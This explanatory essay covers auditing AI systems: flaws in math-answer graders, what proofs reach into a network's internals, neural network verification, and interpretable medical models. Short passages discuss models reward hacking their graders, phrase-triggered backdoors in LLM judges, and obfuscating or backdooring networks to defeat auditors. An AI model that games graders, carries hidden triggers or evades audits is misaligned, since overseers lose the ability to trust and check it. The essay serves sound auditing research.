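# Auditing small inspectable components and large opaque models

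## What is being audited, and what does an audit have to establish?

An audit of an AI system is a systematic test of whether a stated claim about the system is true, carried out by someone who need not trust the system's builder. Some AI systems consist of parts that a person can read, such as a short list of rules, a score that adds up a few weighted numbers, or a few lines of code. Others are large neural networks, in which millions or billions of learned numbers (the weights) together turn an input into an output, and nobody can follow the computation even with access to all the weights. Engineers can often build the same system either way. The readable version is often easier to audit, but how much easier depends on the claim being tested.

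### One grader, built three ways

An audit might examine a program that grades answers to mathematics problems, which the research literature mostly calls a verifier. Developers need many verifiers because they train language models by having the model attempt a problem, having a verifier accept or reject the attempt, and adjusting the weights to make accepted attempts more likely. In this example, the correct answer to each problem is on file.

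The simplest grader compares the submitted answer with the one on file, character by character, and accepts only a match. An auditor can read this program in a few seconds and know its verdict on every possible answer, but does not yet know how often a match coincides with being right. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem that asks for the probability that exactly four of seven islands hold treasure, if each has a one-in-five chance. The answer on file was 448/15625, and a language model answered 0.028672, which is the same number. A rule-based checker rejected it, despite being more lenient than a character-by-character comparison.

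Graders made of hand-written equivalence rules often reject right answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used graders of this kind. More than 99% of the answers each grader accepted were right, but on average the graders accepted only 86% of the right answers. Such rules can fail to match 0.5π with 90°, or 3 hours with 180 minutes. *TinyV* (2025) traces most of the wrongful rejections to ordinary words mixed into the response or the reference answer.

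Reading the code of a few short Python checks can reveal flaws that casual testing would probably miss. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026), which describes a method in which a language model writes and revises such checks, prints a set of three for AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. One check requires the final answer to match the one on file, another rejects a response that gives two different final answers, and the third rejects reasoning that looks unfinished or circular. A response has to pass all three. The code shows that a correct response fails if the word "try" occurs twelve times in it. It also shows that, except for simple fractions, the matching check reduces each answer to the first number it contains, so 2√3 would pass where the right answer is 2√5. This flaw does no harm on AIME, where every answer is a whole number, but it could cause errors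 if someone reused the checks on other problems. The code of the checks does not show how a language model extracts the final answer and other fields from the response before the checks run.

The developer can instead give the problem, the answer on file and the response to a large language model (LLM) and ask for a verdict. This LLM judge is one kind of learned evaluator, a trained model that scores or accepts another model's outputs. It can treat 3 hours and 180 minutes as equal without a written rule. But an auditor cannot tell from the weights what it will accept, and has to run it to find out. In another case from Cai and colleagues, the right answer was −50, the response ended in a long run of empty answer boxes, and an LLM verifier gave it full marks. An LLM verifier also rejected the pirate's 0.028672, which a software library for comparing mathematical expressions accepted, so an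 LLM's flexibility does not guarantee a correct verdict even where it should help. Over 500 problems, their rule-based checker rejected 52 right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while the LLM verifier rejected 81 right answers and accepted 168 wrong ones.

### Audits and access

The character match and the Python checks are inspectable components, which means they are small and simple enough for a person to follow how they turn inputs into outputs. The LLM judge is an opaque model because a person cannot follow its computation even with access to all its weights.

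Writers on auditing disagree about how much the word "audit" should cover. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) uses a recent MIT Press book's definition of an audit as an evaluation of the core claims, expectations or standards that apply to a system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, separates verification, which checks whether a specific claim or property is true, from evaluation, which measures or characterises a system in any way. The audits it proposes do both, and cover a company's records and practices as well as its models. The narrower task of testing a claim is enough for comparing a rule list with a neural network.

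Independence matters on any of these definitions. Diakopoulos suggests using "evaluation" or "assurance" instead when a product team examines its own product. An opaque system can still be audited. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define auditability as a system's capacity for independent, systematic evaluation against set standards, whether or not the system itself is transparent or explainable. Their example of an audit is ProPublica's examination of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending for the American justice system. The news organisation reported bias against defendants of colour.

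An auditor's access to a system is separate from their ability to understand it. With black-box access, the auditor chooses inputs and sees only the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor also sees the weights and the internal activations, which are the intermediate numbers a network computes to produce its output. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, count the ability to retrain the model as part of white-box access, place various degrees of grey-box access between the two, and add "outside-the-box" access to things like training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, instead count source code and the training procedure as part of white-box access, and observe that it usually excludes the training data. They also argue that every audit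 should have at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system being audited.

"Black-box" here describes the access an auditor is given, while "opaque" describes the model itself, though the two terms are easy to confuse. Someone who can only query a ten-line rule list over the internet has black-box access to an inspectable component, and a researcher who has downloaded a language model has white-box access to an opaque one.

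### Size, readability and openness

Advocates of transparent models tend to conflate three properties: the model is small, a person can read it, and outsiders have the weights or the code. A model can have any one of these without the others.

A decision tree reaches a verdict through a chain of yes-or-no questions, each of which can be in plain English. If every verdict takes twenty questions and each answer leads to a different next question, the tree holds 2²⁰ − 1 questions, a little over a million. Each question may be easy to read, but the tree is far too large for anyone to follow. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) similarly observes that a person cannot work out a decision by thought when there are too many rules, even simple ones. Conversely, a neural network with thirty weights would fit on an index card, but a reader might still learn nothing from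 it. Lipton (2016) concludes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, and that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list could be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network.

A credit scoring model can be readable without being open. According to Lipton, the American company FICO trains its credit models with logistic regression, partly because it is interpretable. Logistic regression adds up weighted features, such as the debt ratio and the number of late payments, and turns the sum into a probability. This interpretability doesn't help an outside auditor who cannot see the weights. By contrast, Qwen2.5-7B, one of the language models that Huang and colleagues tried as graders, has roughly seven billion weights that anyone can download but nobody can read as a procedure.

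Size and openness are also separate properties. The same Qwen model is large but open, while a firm can keep even three short checks secret. Secrecy is sometimes justified, because people game rules they know. Lipton mentions that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which does not change their ability to repay. Openness gives auditors access but settles little else. *Frontier AI Auditing* covers only models with closed weights, partly because much of its framework is designed to overcome barriers to access that open weights often remove.

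### Following the whole, understanding the parts

"Readable" still covers two different things, and Lipton has names for them. A model has simulatability if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. It has decomposability if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation of its own, as when one node of a decision tree stands for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. (A further notion of his, algorithmic transparency, is about the training procedure, for instance whether one can prove that it settles on a unique solution. It has less bearing on a finished model.)

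The tree with a million questions is decomposable, but whether a person can simulate it depends on the definition. Lipton splits simulatability into two subtypes, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the work needed for one prediction. The tree is too large to meet the first, but it meets the second, because a single verdict takes only twenty questions, which a person can work through in a few minutes. An auditor who wants to know why a bank refused one loan needs only a single path through the tree. To find out whether the tree could ever refuse someone for a forbidden reason, the auditor has to examine all of it or have a computer search it.

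Later writers have kept Lipton's vocabulary but changed the logic a little. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats every simulatable model as also decomposable, and says that a decomposable model becomes simulatable when it is self-contained enough for a person to reason about as a whole. The first claim does not seem to follow from Lipton's definitions. Someone with a pencil could step through the thirty-weight network in ten minutes without knowing what any weight stands for. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses Lipton's levels, and caps the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. The choice of cap is a matter of judgement. Lipton grants that "reasonable" time is subjective, but he thinks the limits of human cognition confine the disagreement to several orders of magnitude.

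Explanations of parts can also mislead. Lipton gives the example of a linear model of flu risk, in which the weight on vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. An auditor who read that weight on its own, as the strength of the link between vaccination and flu risk, would quite possibly get a wrong idea of what vaccination does. Inputs without a clear meaning, such as anonymised or heavily engineered features, rule out decomposability from the start.

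### Four claims an auditor might test

Ease of audit is relative to the claim under test, and the three graders do not differ by the same amount on every claim.

Readability helps least in establishing that a system's outputs are right. The auditor runs the grader on answers whose correctness is already known and counts the mistakes, whether the grader is a line of code or a language model. In training, the most important measure is usually the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts. If an auditor draws 3,000 wrong answers at random and the grader accepts none, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1% for answers drawn in the same way. That bound may not hold during training, because the model drifts towards whatever its grader accepts and its answers soon stop resembling the sample. Huang and colleagues found that some graders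 with better accuracy on labelled examples were more open to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the grader was meant to measure.

An auditor can sometimes check answers without examining what produced them. Anyone can check a claimed factorisation of a large number by multiplying the factors, whether a mathematician or an opaque network found them. Factorisation has a checkable success criterion, which is a test that a simple procedure can run on the output without relying on the model that produced it. Proof checkers provide such a test for proofs in a formal language. No comparable test exists for the quality of an essay, so grading essays by machine requires a learned evaluator, which must then be audited as well.

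A claim may instead be that some property holds for every input, for example that the grader never accepts a response with no final answer. Reading the Python checks nearly settles this, because the matching check rejects a response whenever it has no final answer to compare, although the language model that extracts the answer might supply one that is not there. For an LLM judge, the run of empty answer boxes is already a counterexample. Without it, no amount of testing could have proved the claim, because a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of a hundred pieces each. Casper and colleagues make this their first objection to black-box audits, noting that testers have to guess which inputs are relevant and miss failures outside the usual test sets.

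An audit may also have to establish that a decision had acceptable reasons, and good predictions are weak evidence of that. Lipton recounts the case of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively, but a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have given them low priority. Casper and colleagues add that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its underlying reasoning is biased, and that a developer who knows the tests in advance can adjust the outputs on just those cases. The Python checks can fail a response for reasons as bad as an LLM judge's might be. Using the word "try" twelve times, for example, is a poor reason to fail a correct response, but the auditor can see that rule and ask for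 its removal.

The hardest claim to establish is that a system has no hidden unwanted behaviour. A system with a planted backdoor behaves normally until a particular phrase appears, and then, for example, accepts any answer. A careful reader would notice the code for this in three short Python functions, provided those functions are the ones actually running. In an LLM judge, the same behaviour could be spread across billions of weights, and an auditor with black-box access would find it only by happening to try the phrase. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four levels of assurance, with the eventual aim of ruling out deception as well as error. The higher levels cost more because the auditor takes less on trust. Researchers have begun to run audits for hidden behaviour on large models in which it was deliberately planted. Even the readable grader has one part that could contain a trigger,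 the language model that extracts the final answer before the checks run.

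## What can be computed or proved from a model's internals?

Testing shows what a model does on the inputs tried. An auditor with white-box access can also analyze the rules or weights directly and, in principle, settle claims about every possible input, such as whether any phrase triggers a backdoor. How long this takes depends on the kind of model and the question.

### Four questions about a decision

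Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compare classes of models by proving how hard it is to compute the answer to a precise question about one decision. If the answer is easier to compute for decision trees than for neural networks, then decision trees count as more interpretable with respect to that question. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that this is the right definition of interpretability, which most writers tie to human understanding. But their method makes it possible to prove or refute the informal belief that some classes of models are more interpretable than others.

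Their illustration is a journal that lets a program accept or reject papers. A rejected author might be told that the paper would have been accepted with a better motivation and two fewer formulas. The explanation could also be that the program rejects any paper that runs over ten pages and uses type smaller than 11 points, whatever else it contains, or that only one in twenty papers gets in without citing the journal.

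To make such explanations exact, let the model be a function f that takes n yes/no features and returns 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). Let x be the input whose decision needs explaining, and S a set of features. A completion is any input z that agrees with x on the features in S, while the other features are free to take any value. An auditor can then ask:

- Is S sufficient for the decision? It is if f(z) = f(x) for every completion z.
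- What is the smallest sufficient set, meaning the one with the fewest features?
- What is the smallest change that flips the decision? This is the smallest number of features in which some input y can differ from x while f(y) ≠ f(x).
- What share of completions keeps the decision? This is the number of completions with f(z) = f(x), divided by 2 to the power of the number of free features.

Computational problems are sorted into standard classes by how hard they are to solve. A problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For an NP-complete problem, a proposed solution is quick to check, but every known method of finding one takes exponentially many steps on the hardest cases. A #P-complete problem asks how many solutions there are, and is probably harder still. Two rarer classes also come up for neural networks. For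 a coNP-complete problem, a counterexample is quick to check, but it is hard to establish that none exists. For a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem, even checking one candidate solution can be as hard as solving a coNP-complete problem.

| Question | Single decision tree | Linear model | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient set? | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
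| What is the smallest change that flips the decision? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| How many completions get a yes? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Analyzing the multilayer network is never easier than analyzing either small model, and is usually harder. Which small model is easier to analyze depends on the question. Finding the smallest sufficient set is easy for a linear model but NP-complete for a tree, and counting completions is #P-complete for a linear model but easy for a tree.

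### A worked example

Suppose a lender gives an applicant 5 points for a steady job, 3 for no missed payments, 2 for savings, 1 for a landline and 1 for a long-held address, and approves anyone with at least 7 points. An applicant with all five has 12 points and gets the loan. Which of the five features were enough to secure it?

No single feature is enough, because even the steady job brings only 5 points if every other answer is "no". The two features with the largest weights are enough, since 5 + 3 = 8. Adding features in order of weight, largest first, always finds a smallest set, because no other set of the same size can score more. The method still works with negative weights or "no" answers if the auditor sorts features by how much each contributes to the actual decision.

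There may be more than one smallest set. A steady job and savings add up to exactly 7, which is also enough. The four lighter features also add up to 7 without the job, and dropping any of them breaks the guarantee. An auditor who found that set first and tried to shorten it would end up with four features when two are enough. Sorting the features by weight avoids this problem in a linear model.

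The smallest change that reverses the approval is two flips. Losing the job leaves 7 points, so the lender still approves, but losing the job and anything else leaves 6 or fewer. If the auditor fixes only the steady job, the other four features can take 16 combinations, and 13 of these completions reach the threshold. The other three are the job alone, the job with a landline, and the job with a long-held address.

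Listing 16 combinations is easy, but 60 free features would give about 10¹⁸. It is faster to go through the features one at a time and record how many combinations reach each possible total. The lender's scorecard has 13 possible totals, from 0 to 12. The list of totals stays short whenever the weights are small whole numbers, and becomes unmanageable only when the weights have very many digits. Barceló and colleagues also show that a computer can approximate the count for any linear model to within a chosen percentage in polynomial time. So the #P-complete entry in the linear model's column should rarely be an obstacle to auditing a real scorecard.

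### Why trees and networks differ

Testing whether a set of features is sufficient for a decision tree's output takes one pass through the tree. The auditor fixes those features, follows both branches wherever the tree tests any other feature, and looks for a leaf with the opposite output. Counting the inputs that the tree classifies as "yes" is nearly as simple, provided that no path tests the same feature twice. In a tree over ten binary features, a leaf at depth four covers 2⁶ = 64 inputs, and the auditor adds up these counts for all the "yes" leaves.

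Finding the smallest sufficient set is harder because the set has to rule out every leaf with the opposite verdict. Different features rule out overlapping groups of leaves, so the auditor may have to try a great many combinations to be sure that no smaller set is sufficient. These results are for a single tree and don't automatically extend to an ensemble in which many trees vote.

Neural networks can be computationally hard to analyze because they can contain any logical circuit. The networks in this comparison are built from ReLUs (rectified linear units), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. With inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU(1 − x) computes "not x", and ReLU(x + y − 1) computes "x and y". These two operations are enough to build any logical formula, so deciding whether some completion changes the network's output can amount to solving an arbitrary logic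 puzzle. This is already hard with only a few layers. Barceló and colleagues also find, using a finer measure of difficulty and an unproven assumption, that the smallest-change question gets harder with depth. Under that assumption, it is harder for 36 layers than for 6 when the networks' weights do not have too many digits.

An auditor can estimate the share of completions for any model, from a scorecard to a language model, by sampling. Ten thousand random completions give the share to within about one percentage point. Sampling fails when the share is tiny but not zero, for example when one rare combination of features opens a backdoor. An estimate accurate to within a given percentage of the share itself must distinguish that case from a true zero. Barceló and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can do this for multilayer networks, though one can for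 linear models.

Small models lose some of their advantage when the auditor cares only about realistic inputs. A set of features counts as sufficient only if fixing those features guarantees the model's output whatever values the others take, including absurd combinations such as a loan applicant with no income who pays high income tax. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) studies what happens when a second model filters out the absurd cases, and finds that the difficulty then depends mainly on the filter. In its example, a small decision tree tells images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1. If the free pixels may take any values, an auditor can find, in polynomial time, a sufficient set of pixels from which none can be removed. If the free pixels have to form a plausible digit, the filter may need to be a deep generative network, and the task becomes NP-hard. The auditor's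 claim about the still-readable tree then depends on an opaque model of what digits look like.

### Proofs about trained networks

Barceló and colleagues ask about one decision at a time, while researchers in neural network verification try to prove that a property holds for a whole region of inputs, such as every image within a small distance of a given photograph. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, even for simple properties.

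The reason is again that a network can encode logic. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test problems that turn logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle is a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With true as 1 and false as 0, that clause fails only when a and b are 0 and c is 1. This is also the only case where ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 instead of 0, so one hidden node per clause is enough to check a proposed solution. A second part of the network gives a positive output whenever an input lies strictly between 0 and 1, and the property excludes such inputs. A program that could quickly verify every network of this kind could quickly solve every puzzle, which almost no computer scientist believes is possible.

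Verification programs work by bounding a network's outputs and splitting the problem into cases. For example, suppose a network takes one input x between −1 and 1 and adds two hidden nodes, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). An auditor wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each node is at most 1, so a simple upper bound on the output is 2, which is too high to prove this. The bound is loose because it adds the nodes' maximum values, which occur at different values of x.

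The auditor then splits on the first node. If it is active, x is at least 0, the second node is 0, and the output is x, which is at most 1. If it is inactive, x is at most 0 and the output is −x, which is also at most 1. Both cases satisfy the claim, so the proof is complete. If one case had still been unclear, the auditor would have split it again on another node.

A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ cases to check. Katz and colleagues worked with networks of 300 ReLUs, which can have about 10⁹⁰ cases. Their algorithm delays splitting into cases for as long as possible. It starts by assigning trial values to all the nodes, lets some of them violate the ReLU rule, and repairs the violations one by one, splitting only where repair fails. *Reluplex* reports that many of the ReLUs never need attention. The number of cases can still grow exponentially in the worst case, as *Introduction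 to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out.

Katz and colleagues proved properties of neural networks that formed an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks take five numbers describing the positions and courses of two aircraft and advise whether to turn. They proved, for example, that the system always outputs "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Earlier dedicated tools had verified networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes.

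### What the verifiers now handle

Researchers compare verification programs every year in VNN-COMP. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the program has to prove the property or produce a counterexample. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report 16 sets of problems in the main track. The 2026 edition had 24, with 3,373 problems on 467 networks.

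The winner in 2026, a program called α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It uses the same two steps as the toy proof above, but bounds each node with linear functions, which are tighter than fixed numbers, and handles many cases in parallel on a graphics processor. Problems on the ACAS Xu networks originally took from seconds to days, and each now has a time limit of 116 seconds.

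The 94% applies to problems selected for the competition, so it isn't the chance of verifying an arbitrary network. Half of the participating teams have to vote for a set of problems before it enters the main track, and the proposers often adapt the networks to what the tools can handle. For instance, the competition includes two vision transformers, from the same family of architectures as language models. Their designers shrank them to two and three layers because transformers are so difficult to verify. The shrunken networks have about 70,000 weights and around 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories. The property to be verified is that the classification stays the same if each pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its range.

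The largest network entered was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The properties for it vary in difficulty and cover changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 pixel values. Qwen2.5-7B, the language model used as a grader in the earlier examples, has about fifty times as many weights. Size is a poor guide to difficulty. One of the hardest sets of problems comes from image classifiers that their developers trained specifically to be easy to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 problems overall, and on 14% of the problems for one of the six networks.

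The properties that can be proved are narrower than most claims an auditor would want to test. They are inequalities between numbers, such as that the advice given to an aircraft stays the same within a given range of distances, or that a larger input never produces a smaller output. Nobody can write "this judge never accepts a wrong proof" as inequalities, because no set of inequalities on tokens defines which proofs are wrong.

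The competition's one set of problems about text covers chatbot safety, such as recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The verifiers then prove that a small network, with 128 hidden nodes, correctly classifies every list within a box around the paraphrases of a sentence. The proof has to leave out the language model, so there is no guarantee for a paraphrase that the model places outside the box.

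An auditor also has to trust the verifier. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it once, but the competition does not yet require a checkable proof when a program reports that no counterexample exists. Ladner and colleagues call requiring such proofs a longer-term goal. Eight of the thirteen programs gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. An unfinished prototype gave 955 such answers, the fourth-placed program 94 and the winner one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while real networks run on rounded numbers, so a result very close to the boundary can depend on the software that runs the network.

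### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

Verifiers usually treat a network as a large set of arithmetic operations. Understanding how a particular network works might make it possible to prove more about it with less computation. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to gain that understanding by reverse-engineering the weights into an algorithm a person can follow.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the idea on transformers small enough to check by brute force. The models were trained to output the largest of K whole numbers, a task called max-of-K. In the main experiment, the input was four numbers from 0 to 63, and 151 separately trained models averaged 99.92% accuracy over all roughly 17 million possible inputs.

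In these models, the attention mechanism, which determines how much each number in the input influences the output, gives about 3.4 times as much weight to a number as to the next smaller one. The model then copies the number with the most weight. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

A proof here combines a computation on the model's weights, which returns a number b, with a mathematical argument that b never exceeds the model's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the computation. A very short proof is always available, because a program that returns 0 for every model never overstates accuracy. It is harder to find a short proof whose bound is also close to the true accuracy.

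The brute-force proof runs the model on every input. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations. A second proof uses the model's structure to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the model handles all the relevant sequences of this kind, it must also handle those that mix in more numbers. This proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer, and still guarantees 95.3% accuracy on average.

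Shorter proofs rely on the full explanation of the model and give much weaker guarantees. One that takes about 2²¹ operations guarantees only 70.2%. These proofs assume the worst about every part that the explanation leaves out, and without care they can assume a case worse than any input could produce. Suppose the output is a sum of two terms that both depend on the largest number in the input. Minimising each term separately is quick, but it may treat the largest number as 60 in one term and 12 in the other. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by moving the average of one term into the other before minimising. Without that step, the guarantee falls from 70.2% to 34.9%. Some of their 102 proof strategies guarantee almost nothing.

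The obstacle to scaling these proofs is that small errors accumulate. Attention in the max-of-K models depends almost entirely on the size of a number, and the small remainder has no visible pattern. A network computes attention by multiplying several matrices, and a proof that simplifies each of them has to allow for the leftover errors combining in the worst possible way. A thousand errors of 0.01 with random signs mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.3, but a proof has to allow for a total of 10 unless it can rule out that they all have the same sign. In the max-of-K models, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error and made the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues could avoid this by multiplying the matrices out in full, but that requires much of the computation that the simplification was meant to avoid.

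They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If so, the problem would get worse with each added layer, and their models had only one. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behavior. An auditor might accept such an estimate for a grader's average accuracy, but it would be weak evidence against a backdoor, because someone may have arranged the weights to make the errors atypical. Other researchers train transformers in which most of the weights are zero, so that there is less to explain.

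Gross and colleagues also tested the method on 604 further models with other values of K. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) later compared four approaches to mechanistic interpretability using criteria from the philosophy of science, and called compact proofs promising. Jaburi had contributed to one of the original proofs, so their assessment is not fully independent. They mention two research groups whose explanations of how a network performs the same task both looked valid but contradicted each other. Compact proofs offer a way to decide between such explanations, because the one closer to what the network does should give a tighter guarantee for the same amount of computation. In the max-of-K models, the guarantees were tighter where the simplified account of attention fitted the weights better.

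### What worst-case hardness implies

If a problem is NP-complete, most computer scientists believe that no method can solve it quickly for every network. We can infer little from this about any particular network. An auditor could try all 32 possible inputs to the lender's scorecard, even if it were a neural network. Verifying the ACAS Xu networks required far fewer than the 10⁹⁰ possible cases. Ordinary networks are not designed to encode difficult puzzles, and the competition results suggest that many with up to a few million weights can be verified, at least for modest properties.

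However, a builder can deliberately make a network harder to verify. Relusplitter, a program used in VNN-COMP, rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but takes longer to verify, by adding nodes that a verifier cannot easily classify as active or inactive. It is meant to produce better test problems, but a dishonest developer could use the same method to keep an auditor from finishing in the time available. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious builder can also give some kinds of model a backdoor that no efficient test will detect, even with full access to the weights.

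An auditor can refuse to certify a network when the verifier runs out of time, even though the timeout does not show that the network is faulty. The builder is then left to supply a network that can be verified. Training a network to be easy to verify lowers its accuracy. Among image classifiers trained this way, the best reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the training aimed at guarantees against changes of 2/255 per pixel, and 58% when it aimed at guarantees against changes of 8/255.

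A model can be easy for a computer to analyse and still be hard for a person to read. A computer could search a decision tree with a million questions in seconds and report whether it ever refuses a loan to an applicant with a given set of features. In a linear model with ten thousand anonymised features, sorting the weights would immediately give the smallest set of features sufficient for any refusal, but the applicant might learn only that the reason was feature 17 together with feature 4,203.

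## Do people find more errors in a small transparent model?

A verification program can only check for faults that an auditor has thought of. Reading a model might also reveal faults nobody suspected. In the best-known example, from hospital medicine, a readable model exposed a dangerous error. But in controlled experiments, ordinary people who could see how a model worked were often worse at correcting its mistakes.

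### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUROC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.) *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes why the project nevertheless decided against using the networks on patients.

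Another method in the project learned explicit rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Lipton recounts this case. Pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and this aggressive treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

The researchers were sure the networks had learned the same pattern, since it was in the data. An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed it, because the test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so a model that gave asthmatics a low risk would have scored better. A network also has no single weight for asthma that a doctor could look up, because the effect passes through many hidden nodes and can vary with the patient's other features.

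Anyone who already suspected the problem could have tested for it by changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in a patient's record and checking whether the predicted risk fell. The researchers could also have repaired the networks, for example by retraining them without the asthma feature. Caruana and colleagues explain that the networks were rejected because nobody could tell what else needed fixing. The networks might also have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, if pregnant women had received aggressive treatment too. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had learned the same asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing a weight by hand.

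Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a more flexible model that was still readable. It is a generalised additive model with some pairwise terms:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a graph of how much one feature adds to the risk score, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of features. The model has 46 graphs and 10 heat maps, few enough for a doctor to look through them all.

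The asthma graph again showed a lower risk. So did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had not recognised as problems. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate graph was strangely flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the dataset had no recorded rates in that range. Normal rates had apparently been entered as zero. The age graph had small jumps at 67 and 86. The first might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, and the second might be an artefact of the model.

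An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not bias the predictions overall. In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), researchers, including a physician, edited the same model with a tool called GAM Changer. They gave asthmatic patients an average risk and smoothed out a sudden rise in risk between the ages of 81 and 87.

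Giving asthmatics an average risk is safer, but that risk is probably still too low, because asthmatics with pneumonia are at much higher risk if they are not hospitalised. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests another repair, adding a missing feature that is highly correlated with asthma and retraining the model. The new model would probably show that asthma itself raises the risk. In either case, the graph reveals the problem but not the correct value.

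Whether the asthma term is an error depends on how people use the model. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the original model is correct for actuarial use but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they actually get, while a doctor needs to know what would happen without that care.

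The pneumonia case is good evidence that reading a model can expose a serious fault that accuracy tests miss, but it doesn't show how often this happens. No second group of doctors searched the neural networks for comparison, and nobody knows how many faults the readers overlooked. Researchers on the original project also had readable models and still missed the suspicious patterns for lung disease and chest pain, although the patterns may have been harder to see in those models.

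### The apartment experiments

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments, the same eight facts about each, and the same predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000. Only the presentation of the model differed. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its coefficients (the "clear" model) or did not (the "black box").

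The two-feature model is simple enough to work out by hand. It adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracts $260,000. The eight-feature model uses the same numbers for bathrooms and floor area, with small adjustments for the other six features.

In the first experiment, 1,250 participants practised on ten apartments and then went through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. A comparison group had no model.

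Seeing the coefficients of the two-feature model made its output much easier to predict. In the 2021 version of the paper, participants who saw them were off by $132,000 on average, compared with $206,000 to $261,000 in the other three groups. Participants who saw all eight coefficients made the largest errors.

This understanding did not make people use the model better. On the ten ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better by copying its predictions. Participants' estimates differed from the model's predictions by an average of $155,000 with the clear two-feature model and $151,000 with the black-box eight-feature model, a difference that was not statistically significant. Having any model mattered much more, reducing the average error in the final price estimates from $331,000 to between $232,000 and $248,000.

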